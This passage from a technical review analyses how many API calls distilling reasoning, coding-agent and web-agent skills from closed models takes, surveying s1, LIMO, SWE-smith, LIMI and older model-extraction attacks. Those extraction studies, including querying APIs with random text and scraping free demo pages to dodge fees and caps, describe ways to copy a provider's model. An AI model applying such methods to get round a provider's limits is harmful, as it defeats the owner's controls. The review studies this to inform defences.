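In the projects so far, the reasoning came from open models, which have no query cap. The teacher for s1 was closed. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose traces Google then made available through its paid interface. They wanted the simplest recipe that would produce a strong reasoning model, so they collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, had Gemini answer all of them, and cut the set to 1,000 in three stages:

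1. **Quality.** They dropped questions on which Gemini's interface had returned an error, which left 54,116. They then removed examples with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, which left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, tried every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with the reference solutions. The team removed any question that either model got right. This left 24,496.
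3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions into fields such as geometry, number theory and quantum theory. The team repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question within it, favoring those with long traces. The longest trace in a field had twice the chance of the second longest, which had twice the chance of the third, and so on.

The team chose 384 of the 1,000 examples separately, from sources it trusted. These included AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini had answered correctly, and MATH questions with correct answers and especially long traces. The team had already removed questions that overlapped with the tests. The final set held 4.7 million tokens.

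Unlike NovaSky and Bespoke Labs, Muennighoff and colleagues did not require correct answers, and only 53.6% of the final traces were correct, as graded by Claude. The student still improved a great deal, which is hard to explain if it was mainly learning new mathematics from the traces. The team's explanation is that the training elicited an ability the student already had, since its pretraining data included plenty of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation. Under a query cap, a developer who can train on wrong answers doesn't have to use calls to replace them.

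#### Training and longer thinking

The best-known s1 result, 56.7% on AIME 2024, comes from combining fine-tuning with a test-time technique called budget forcing. A reasoning model normally produces a special marker at the end of its reasoning, before its answer. Budget forcing suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, so the model keeps reasoning and sometimes catches a mistake. It can also cut a trace short by inserting the marker early.

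| | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Training accounts for seven of the nine additional AIME questions and nearly all of the gain on MATH-500. Budget forcing added the other two questions, but its benefit leveled off when the team suppressed the marker six times, and beyond some point the model got stuck in loops. Budget forcing requires no calls to the teacher, so the middle row, without forcing, better shows how much 1,000 traces can transfer. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so the student was within three questions of its teacher before any forcing.

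#### How much the selection mattered

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained students on other selections from the same pool. For this comparison they capped the length of thinking, which slightly changes the scores. The student trained on the chosen 1,000 traces got 50.0% on AIME, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond.

With 1,000 examples picked at random, the student scored 36.7% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH-500 and 52.0% on GPQA. With 1,000 spread evenly across fields regardless of difficulty, it scored 26.7% on AIME, no better than before training, and 91.2% on MATH-500. The 1,000 longest traces gave the best GPQA score of any 1,000-example set, 59.6%, but a worse result on AIME. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, 92.8% and 58.1%, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

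Careful selection seems to have mattered for AIME but hardly at all for MATH-500, where even random examples delivered most of the gain. The comparison with the full pool is inconclusive on AIME, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points in favor of the chosen 1,000 to 20 points in favor of the full 59,000. The other 58,000 examples may have added nothing, or they may have helped the model answer as many as six more questions, a gain that a 30-question test could not reliably detect.

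#### 1,000 calls or 59,000?

The s1 team trained its model on 1,000 examples, but called Gemini at least 59,029 times to get them. The discarded traces were almost as long as the kept ones. Gemini averaged 3,600 tokens of thinking per question, so it wrote over 200 million tokens in total, and the student was trained on fewer than 5 million of them. A cap of 10,000 or even 50,000 calls would have stopped the project as the team ran it.

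Much of that spending was avoidable, because most of the filters do not depend on Gemini's answers:

- Many formatting faults are visible in the question.
- The difficulty filter uses two open models and a reference solution. Running it first would have cut the number of calls to about 27,000.
- Sorting questions into fields requires only the questions.
- Favoring long traces does require traces, and so does picking out the questions that Gemini answered correctly.

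The grading and sorting used another closed model, Claude, perhaps 100,000 times or more. Those calls would not have counted toward a cap on Gemini, and an open model could probably have done the same work.

Trace length is harder to replace. The developer could have had an open reasoning model such as QwQ answer all the questions and used the length of its traces instead of Gemini's. Gemini would then have been needed only for the final 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test this, but a week after releasing s1 they tried something similar, having R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and training the student again. The result, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, 94.4% on MATH-500 and 60.6% on GPQA Diamond without any forcing. On AIME 2025, which was new at the time, it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for the original s1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey,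 treats s1.1 as the main version of the model.

The first teacher had to answer 59,000 questions, and the second only about 1,000. The list of questions is public, so anyone distilling a third teacher can start from it. For a skill like this one and a student like Qwen2.5-32B, a cap of 1,000 calls would be too loose to prevent distillation, even though s1 needed many more. But the method depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning. If Google had returned only final answers, the team would have had no Gemini traces to train on.

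Someone without such a list could still send 1,000 random questions. Going by the random selection above, the student would then have scored about 37% on AIME and 91% on MATH-500.

### LIMO: 817 examples, then 800

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the idea furthest in *LIMO*, arguing that a few hundred well-chosen demonstrations are enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning in a model that has absorbed enough mathematics in pretraining. People often confuse the paper's two versions, which have different datasets and scores.

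For the first version, in February 2025, the team started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, it kept only problems that stronger reasoning models, including R1 and DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight student, often failed to solve. After balancing the subjects, it had 817 problems. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, so this version was only partly distillation. The student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500.

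The second version spells out the procedure and is distillation throughout. Ye and colleagues dropped every problem that the 7-billion-weight model solved within four attempts. DeepSeek's distilled student then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and they kept those it solved once, twice or three times. That left 2,125 problems that were very hard for the model but not beyond it. R1, the distilled student and QwQ-32B (a later release than the preview that NovaSky used) each wrote several solutions to every problem. A simple formula scored the solutions:

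- 30% for length
- 20% for words of checking, such as "verify"
- 25% for tentative words, such as "perhaps"
- 25% for connecting words, such as "therefore"

The team took the best solution to each problem and kept the 800 with the highest scores. The student's results rose to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500.

"Several solutions" means at least two from each of three models for each of 2,125 problems, or at least 12,750 calls, including at least 4,250 to R1. The earlier filtering took many more. None of these calls was capped, because all the models were open. A developer could also have used open models for the filtering and sent only the last 800 questions to a closed teacher.

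LIMO filtered its problems with a model that had been trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. That model made 32 attempts at each problem, and by DeepSeek's measurement it was better at AIME than the student LIMO produced. If R1 had been closed and well protected, the filter model would not have existed. QwQ might have worked instead, but LIMO does not show that 800 examples would be enough for a developer starting without any strong reasoning model.

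Ye and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to plain distillation. They had R1 write solutions to three sets of 500 problems and trained the same student on each set. The hardest set consisted of past AIME questions. The student trained on it scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points higher than when trained on easy problems, and 91.2% on MATH-500. Producing this set took 500 calls if R1 answered each question once, and more if they discarded wrong answers. The questions needed no elaborate selection, because old AIME papers are easy to find.

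Solution quality also mattered. In the first version of the paper, the team sorted solutions to another 500 problems into five grades. Students trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the worst. The low-grade solutions were mostly short, with little explanation or checking, which suggests that students need full traces rather than terse correct answers.

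LIMO's headline comparison is misleading. It reports an improvement from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME with 1% of the data, but the 6.5% is the score of a student that the team had fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public collection. That training made the student worse than the untouched model, which scored 16.5%. The gain from LIMO's examples is therefore about 41 points in the paper's first version, which is still large. The team's other large comparison set, a 114,000-example successor to Bespoke-Stratos, brought the student to only 80.6% on MATH-500. Bespoke Labs had reached 93.0% with 17,000 examples from the same teacher, so unsuitable training settings may have lowered the larger set's result.

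LIMO's result also depends on the student model. After training on the 800 examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.5% on AIME and an older 32-billion-parameter one scored 9.2%.

### The results side by side

The scores below are for students with 32 billion weights and exclude budget forcing. Bespoke Labs used NovaSky's evaluation code, so the starting scores for Bespoke-Stratos are NovaSky's.

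| Project | Teacher | Student | Kept examples | Calls to the teacher | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | R1 (partly trained) and V3 | Qwen2.5-32B | 804,745 | unknown, over 600,000 | ? → 72.6 | ? → 94.3 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | unknown | 16.7 → 43.3 | 76.2 → 82.4 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16,700 | unknown | 16.7 → 63.3 | 76.2 → 93.0 |
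| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | at least 59,029 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 |
| s1.1 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 94.4 |
| LIMO, first version | R1, other models and people | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | unknown | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 |
| LIMO, second version | R1, its distilled student, QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 800 | at least 12,750 | 16.5 → 63.3 | 79.4 → 95.6 |
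| LIMO, past AIME questions | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 500 | at least 500 | 16.5 → 51.5 | 79.4 → 91.2 |

The same student scored 16.5%, 16.7% or 26.7% on AIME before training, depending on who tested it, and DeepSeek's distilled model scored 72.6% in DeepSeek's test but 66.7% in Bespoke Labs' test. Differences of two or three questions between rows therefore mean very little. The gains within rows are more reliable, since each team tested the student in much the same way before and after training, and the smallest gain is seven questions.

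Between 500 and 17,000 examples, the score has almost no relation to the size of the dataset. The teacher seems to matter more. In both cases where a team switched to R1 and kept the recipe or the questions nearly constant, the student did better. But the strongest available teacher isn't necessarily the best one. Muennighoff and colleagues got worse results with traces from Claude 3.7, a newer model than R1. Still, a cap based on how many outputs a student needed from an older teacher could be too loose for a newer one.

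In early 2025, 60% on AIME was remarkable for an open model of this size, but the strongest models now answer nearly every question on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond correctly. Yan and colleagues' student, with only 4 billion weights, beat R1 on AIME 2024. An owner deciding on a cap today would be trying to protect skills that open models do not yet have. There may be no open model able to filter questions for those skills, and the student may have learned much less in pretraining for the traces to bring out.

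## Agent skills from recorded attempts at software and web tasks

An agent acts through a scaffold, a program that gives the model a task and tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model replies with some reasoning and one action, the scaffold carries out the action, and the model receives the result before choosing the next one. Each reply is a separate call, so a trajectory with 19 actions takes 19 calls. Large distillation campaigns have targeted the skills that agents need for this work.

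### SWE-Gym: 491 trajectories

The usual test for coding agents is SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports, called issues, from software projects on GitHub. An agent resolves an issue if the project's tests pass after the agent edits the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues that people checked for clarity, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 easier ones.

For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues built 2,438 similar tasks from 11 other projects. Two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted them, and the team kept the 491 trajectories that passed the tests. Training on these raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, from 7.0% to 20.6% on Verified and from 3.0% to 15.3% on Lite. Its score was still rising when the team's computing budget ran out.

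Part of that gain probably came from learning to work with the scaffold. In a second scaffold, which leads the model through fixed stages, the same student resolved 19.0% of Lite without any training, more than the trained student resolved in the first scaffold. The untrained student could evidently repair code much better than its starting score of 3.0% suggests, so the teacher's trajectories seem to have at least partly elicited an ability it already had.

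Pan and colleagues had the trained student attempt each task six times, which produced 868 successful trajectories. When they added these to the teacher's original 491 and trained again, the score on Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They thought a better reinforcement learning method might help.

### SWE-smith: 5,016 trajectories

Suitable tasks were scarce, because someone had to set up each old version of a project and check that its tests ran. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead used simple programs and language models to insert bugs into working code from 128 projects, and kept the bugs that made a test fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360.

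Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded 6,457 times. The team had found that repeated solutions to easy tasks made the student worse, so it kept at most three trajectories per task, 5,016 in total. The student, again Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, improved from 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified. Claude scored 58.2% in the same scaffold.

A smaller run is more informative about a cap. The team trained the same student on 500 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had attempted 1,000 tasks, and the student scored 28.2%. Its gain was nearly two-thirds of the larger run's, with a tenth of the data and weaker teachers.

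Hard examples also seem to have mattered less here than they did for s1 and LIMO. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight students on four sets of 500 trajectories, ranging from mostly easy to mostly hard, and the students scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, respectively. Claude solved 58.6% of the easy tasks and 17.0% of the hard ones. A developer with a limited number of calls to Claude could use easier tasks and get over three times as many successes per attempt, without clearly lowering the student's score.

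A student trained on 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved 21.2% of new SymPy issues, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 trajectories from 100 projects. This is consistent with narrow skills being easier to copy, but the test had only 22 issues, so the difference is less than two issues.

### Later work on coding agents

Most later datasets are larger than SWE-Gym's. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used 3,321 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Yang and colleagues report that its 32-billion-weight student scored 34.4% on Verified. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes a set of more than 8,000 successful trajectories from several closed models. One experiment in *ZGCM-1* (2026) used 22,309 trajectories, 15,748 of which had passed a check for success. The same project found that mixing in general instruction data produced a better agent than training on agent data alone. The general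 data doesn't have to come from the same teacher, so it need not count against a cap.

It is unclear whether a developer should use teacher calls to collect more trajectories or better ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training sets of up to 2,000 trajectories and found an effect of about 12.7% from adding more, compared with 3.6% from filtering for quality at the largest size. But it mainly measured how well the student predicted other recorded trajectories, which is only loosely related to whether an agent finishes its tasks.

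Having the student start an attempt and the teacher take over partway reduces the number of teacher calls per trajectory and may reduce the total. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses this method so that the teacher demonstrates how to recover from the student's own mistakes. A student trained on 961 of these trajectories and 961 ordinary ones resolved 23 more issues on Verified than one trained on 2,000 ordinary ones.

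### LIMI: 78 trajectories

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the fewest examples in *LIMI*, and present their result as proof that agents need very few. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5, the teacher, on 78 programming and research tasks, repeating each until they succeeded. The main student model was GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights. Its average score on AgencyBench, a test of long multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. A smaller version with 106 billion weights rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

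LIMI's 78 trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Together they hold about 3.3 million tokens, compared with 4.7 million in s1's 1,000 examples. LIMI's dataset therefore has 92% fewer examples than s1's but only about 30% fewer tokens.

GLM-4.5 was also already a capable agent. Its developers had trained it for tool use, and before it was trained on LIMI's 78 trajectories, it beat the three other open models in the comparison, the best of which scored 27.5%. LIMI therefore shows what these trajectories can add to a model with a great deal of agent training, which is a much weaker claim than that they can create an agent.

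The bigger problem is the test, AgencyBench, which has only ten tasks and was built with help from several people who also wrote the LIMI paper. LIMI illustrates its queries with a project to program the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten test tasks. Another test task uses the DynToM dataset, and the DynToM paper is one of the sources of the training queries. The training and the test also used the same command-line environment.

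Gains on other tests were small. Across seven scores for tool use, programming and scientific computing, the student's average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% in that environment, and by about one point outside it. Before training, GLM-4.5 scored higher on these tests outside the environment (48.7%) than in it, so it may have partly learned how to work in that environment. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents trained on trajectories often fail after small changes to their interface.

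Xiao and colleagues emphasize that LIMI beat a GLM-4.5 fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset, which scored 47.8%, hardly better than without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a third dataset, of 260 trajectories, lowered the score to 29.2%. As with LIMO, the comparison mostly shows that the other data were a poor fit for the student and the test. No outside team appears to have published a reproduction of LIMI, though one may exist. Until someone gets a similar gain on an independent test, LIMI's result with 78 examples is weak evidence for setting a cap.

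### Web agents: 2,322 trajectories

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, give the best-documented recent case. Their main test was WebArena, which has tasks on working copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a code repository. The teacher, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, did nearly all the work of building the dataset:

1. It explored six sites 1,500 times in the role of various invented users, and wrote two tasks after each visit, with hints about what success would look like.
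2. It attempted each of the 3,000 tasks without seeing the hints.
3. It judged each attempt with the help of the hints. Lù and Reddy kept the 2,322 that it judged successful.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Training raised its success rate on 381 WebArena tasks from 31.0% to 41.5%, matching a model from the same family with three times as many weights but without this training. The teacher's success rate was 51.2%. When Lù and Reddy skipped the judging and trained on failures as well, the student reached only 37.0%.

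The student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on WorkArena, a set of office software tasks that was not in its training data. More than half of the additional successes were in ordering items from a catalog, where its score rose from 57.8% to 96.7%. The training sites included a shop, so these tasks were fairly similar to ones it had practiced. Its score on filtering lists stayed at 1.7%.

#### Removing or shortening the reasoning

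In its replies, Gemini wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning before each action. Lù and Reddy retrained the student on the same trajectories with that reasoning removed or shortened.

| Reasoning in the training data | Success on WebArena (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5 |
| Removed | 33.6 |
| Each block cut to 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Each block cut to 250 characters | 26.8 |
| No training | 31.0 |

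Without the reasoning, the student gained only 2.6 points instead of 10.5, and with 381 tasks even that gain could be noise. Cutting the reasoning blocks to 250 characters left the student worse than before training. Lù and Reddy suspect that it learned to stop reasoning partway through.

This suggests that an owner may protect an agent skill better by withholding reasoning than by setting a moderate cap. Truncating the reasoning offers no more protection than withholding it, because a developer can delete the broken-off text. The owner would also have to control what the model writes in its visible replies, since the student learned from those. When Lù and Reddy let Gemini think for longer before replying, the student scored only 24.4%. They guess that more of the reasoning then stayed hidden and the visible part became a summary.

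### From trajectories to calls

Suppose a developer makes $A$ attempts with the teacher, an attempt takes $s$ calls on average, and a share $r$ of the attempts succeed and stay in the training set. Then

$$\text{calls} = A \times s, \qquad \text{kept trajectories} = A \times r, \qquad \text{calls per kept trajectory} = \frac{s}{r}$$

SWE-Gym has the most complete published figures. Pan and colleagues recorded 491 successful attempts and 5,557 failures, or 6,048 in all. Successes and failures both averaged just under 40 messages. The model and the scaffold take turns, so each attempt took about 19 model calls.

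- Calls: 6,048 × 19 ≈ 115,000
- Share kept: 491 / 6,048 ≈ 8.1%
- Calls per kept trajectory: 19 / 0.081 ≈ 234

The kept trajectories contain only about 9,300 of those calls, and the rest were made in failed attempts. The true total was probably a little higher because some runs crashed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29 steps when it resolved an issue on SWE-bench Verified. Assuming the same average for the 17,906 attempts in SWE-smith, they took about 520,000 calls. Failed attempts may have run longer, but the limit of 75 steps per attempt puts the maximum at about 1.3 million calls. For the web study, Lù and Reddy report 16,353 steps in the successful attempts and 40% more data with the failures included, or about 23,000 steps in total.

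| Project | Teacher | Score before → after (%) | Attempts | Kept trajectories | Calls for the attempts | Calls per kept trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0 → 20.6 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6,048 | 491 | about 115,000 | 234 |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8 → 40.2 (SWE-bench Verified) | 17,906 | 5,016 | about 520,000 or more | 104 or more |
| LIMI | GPT-5 | 45.1 → 73.5 (AgencyBench) | unknown | 78 | unknown | unknown |
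| Lù and Reddy | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0 → 41.5 (WebArena) | 3,000 | 2,322 | about 23,000 | 10 |

LIMI's 78 successful trajectories alone took over 3,000 calls, if they had as many tokens per call as SWE-Gym's. GPT-5 also wrote several thousand candidate tasks for LIMI, and the team used 18 of them.

The web study's explorations took perhaps another 13,000 to 30,000 calls, and writing and judging the tasks took thousands more. A different model could have done this work, as with s1's filtering.

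Better teachers spend fewer calls on failed attempts. On the same 230 tasks with the same settings, GPT-4o succeeded 8.3% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.1%. At 19 calls per attempt, GPT-4o needs about 230 calls per kept trajectory and Claude about 65. A teacher that always succeeded would need only 19, so a cap based on SWE-Gym's 115,000 calls would be far too loose for a modern teacher.

A cap of 10,000 calls would have prevented SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and the web study as their teams ran them, but it might have allowed a smaller version of the web study. When Lù and Reddy trained on 715 of their trajectories, with 5,060 steps in total, the student still reached 37.0% and achieved more than half of the full gain. Those trajectories took about 7,000 calls, allowing for failed attempts.

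A much lower cap on calls would restrict the distillation of agent skills more than that of mathematics. A budget of 1,000 calls would be enough to replace s1's whole training set with traces from a new teacher, but it would yield at most about 50 trajectories of SWE-Gym's length. The cap would also restrict honest users, because a researcher who gives the model 50 software tasks of that length would use up the same allowance.

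## Experiments that tried to copy one narrow skill

Some researchers have tried to copy skills much narrower than competition mathematics or software repair, such as telling whether a film review is favorable. This work began before chatbots, under the name "model extraction".

### Extraction studies from 2019 to 2023

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained Google model that developers fine-tuned for one task at a time. The team trained the teacher models itself and estimated what the API calls would have cost at Google's prices. To test whether someone without the teacher's training data could still copy it, the team sent it text unrelated to the task. Some prompts were random strings of words, and others came from Wikipedia. For reading comprehension, the team made up "questions"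 by drawing random words from a paragraph and putting a word like "what" in front. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT on the teacher's answers.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied commercial translation services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained new models on the German translations. Google's listed price for that much text was $12,803. They estimated that a program could instead collect the translations from a free demonstration page for about $10 of computer time, since many such pages had no limit on use.

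In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues applied the idea to ChatGPT. They sent it the roughly 100,000 questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers are phrases from a given paragraph. The prompt asked for the exact phrase, in a fixed format, or the word "UNSURE". About a sixth of the calls failed or returned unusable replies, which left 83,335 answers. Collecting them took 48 hours. The team then trained RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model from BERT's family, on 76,130 of the answers and kept the rest for testing.

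| Task | Teacher | Calls | Cost | Teacher's score | Student's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | BERT | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | BERT | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | BERT | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
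| Yes-or-no questions, more calls | BERT | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| English to German | Google Translate | about 4.5 million | $10 to $12,803 | 32.0 BLEU | 31.5 BLEU | 65.6 BLEU |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | about 100,000 | $50 | 87 F1 | 87 F1 | 87 F1 |

Agreement is how closely the student's answers match the teacher's, whether or not those are correct. F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer, and BLEU measures it with a reference translation. The BERT rows show results with Wikipedia text.

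These numbers are old, and most were higher than necessary even then. With a tenth of the calls, about 6,700, the sentiment student still scored 89.6%. But the yes-or-no student, with about 940 calls, scored 62.1%, the same as always giving the more common answer. The experiments also deliberately used inefficient prompts. BERT scored 84.1 F1 after training on a tenth of SQuAD's real questions and answers, but only 72.4 with the same number of scrambled ones, so a developer with realistic questions would probably have needed fewer calls. The translation students needed millions of sentences partly because they had no pretraining and had to learn both languages from the teacher's output.

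*Model Leeching* is also weaker evidence of a copied ability than its matching scores suggest. The same small models did about as well on the test when Birch and colleagues trained them on SQuAD's original human answers, so ChatGPT had supplied cheap labels for a skill that anyone could already train. Its answers did make the students more like ChatGPT, raising the rate of identical answers by up to 10.5 points. There is also little reason to think the method needed 100,000 calls. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reran it with budgets of 100 to 10,000 and found that the student's capability fell, most sharply between 1,000 and 10,000.

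### The False Promise: broad imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested and mostly rejected the belief that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had almost caught up with it. Many people held that belief by May 2023, after the release of Alpaca and Vicuna.

Like Vicuna, "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used ChatGPT answers that people had already posted: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public collection that compares ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 examples from chatbots on Discord. Its students ranged from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, to a LLaMA model with 13 billion, and they trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

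About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team had left out programming questions because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings.

The team then ran three tests with right and wrong answers: MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. The students did no better than the same models before training, and some scores fell as the team added data, though larger students scored higher.

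Style explains why the ratings and the tests conflict. The team measured how closely the student models' answers resembled ChatGPT's, using the similarity between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt as a ceiling.

| | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
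| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In one example, the student had to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. It produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

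### The 6,000 examples that did work

A second experiment in the same paper is cited less often but matters more for a query cap. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, such as one asking for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these and asked it to write more questions in the same style, each with an answer of a few words, until they had 6,000 pairs. Each prompt asked for a series of pairs, so the team probably needed far fewer than 6,000 calls.

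| Student | Before training (%) | After broad imitation (%) | After 6,000 targeted examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31% on the same test. The targeted examples therefore closed about a third of the gap for the smaller student and nearly two-thirds for the larger one, while broad imitation widened it for both. At around 20 tokens each, the 6,000 short pairs total roughly 120,000 tokens, about a thousandth of the largest broad dataset.

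Part of the explanation is that the broad data contained few examples of this task. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests, only 16% were general questions, and the rest ranged from programming to brainstorming. A developer who wants to match a teacher at everything has to cover all of these areas, while one who wants a single skill can use every call for it. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) say this is why copying general instruction-following typically takes a much larger budget than copying one capability.

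Answer format probably explains some of the difference too. An answer on Natural Questions counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and the prompts in this experiment included no sample answers. A student that has learned to reply in paragraphs will lose points even when its facts are right, so training on three-word replies will raise its score. It's hard to tell how much of the five- and seven-point gains came from format, because the team did not train a student on short answers from another source.

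The 6,000 examples can't have taught the student most of the facts in the test, unless the generated questions happened to overlap with it heavily. They seem mainly to have elicited facts LLaMA had learned in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues take this view of fine-tuning in general. They warn that when a training answer states a fact the student didn't learn in pretraining, the student can lower its loss only by learning to make specific claims confidently without any basis, and it may then do the same with other questions. Stronger teachers' answers contain more such facts, so imitating them could make a weak student less truthful.

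The failure of broad imitation is less conclusive than the paper's title implies. The team used simple training methods and made only one pass through its data. Zheng and colleagues trained a student on more ShareGPT data, and its MMLU score improved. With a better training recipe, a student could evidently learn more than style from ChatGPT conversations.

### What changed by 2025

Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that catching up with closed models would require either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or better pretrained models. Less than two years later, the s1 project achieved a large gain from 1,000 traces. That result is closer to their second experiment than to a refutation of their conclusion, because s1 aimed at a narrow skill and its student model had been pretrained on far more mathematics than LLaMA. An older student model trained on LIMO's examples did far worse.

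The other large change was that teachers began to show their reasoning. ChatGPT in 2023 usually gave a short explanation at most, so a student model had to learn how to get from the question to the answer with little guidance. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much these reasoning traces help, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, as the student. On GSM8K, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.8% and 54.8% after training on traces from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. It scored only 0.8% before training, so it was probably not working through the problems at all, and much of the gain may have come from getting it to do so. The traces helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the student scored 11.3% with questions and answers alone and 12.1% to 16.3% with traces.

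Training on final answers alone can even damage a student model that already reasons. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights on chemistry answers that had no traces. The models quickly began to skip their own reasoning, because the training rewarded answering immediately. The team largely prevented this by excluding from the loss the part of each example where the trace would have been, which required nothing from a teacher. The owner of a teacher model therefore can't rely on hidden traces to cause this damage.

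The third change was that developers aimed at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and an authoritative tone earns nothing.

### Missing facts and borrowed habits

*The False Promise*'s claim about knowledge has held up best. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) separates skills from knowledge using made-up tables of numbers and multi-step problems that require looking up those numbers. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student's own answers. A 4-billion-weight student trained this way carried out the steps in the right format but recalled the wrong entries, for example 0135 instead of 8135. If the student hardly ever writes the right number, the teacher has little chance to reward that answer.

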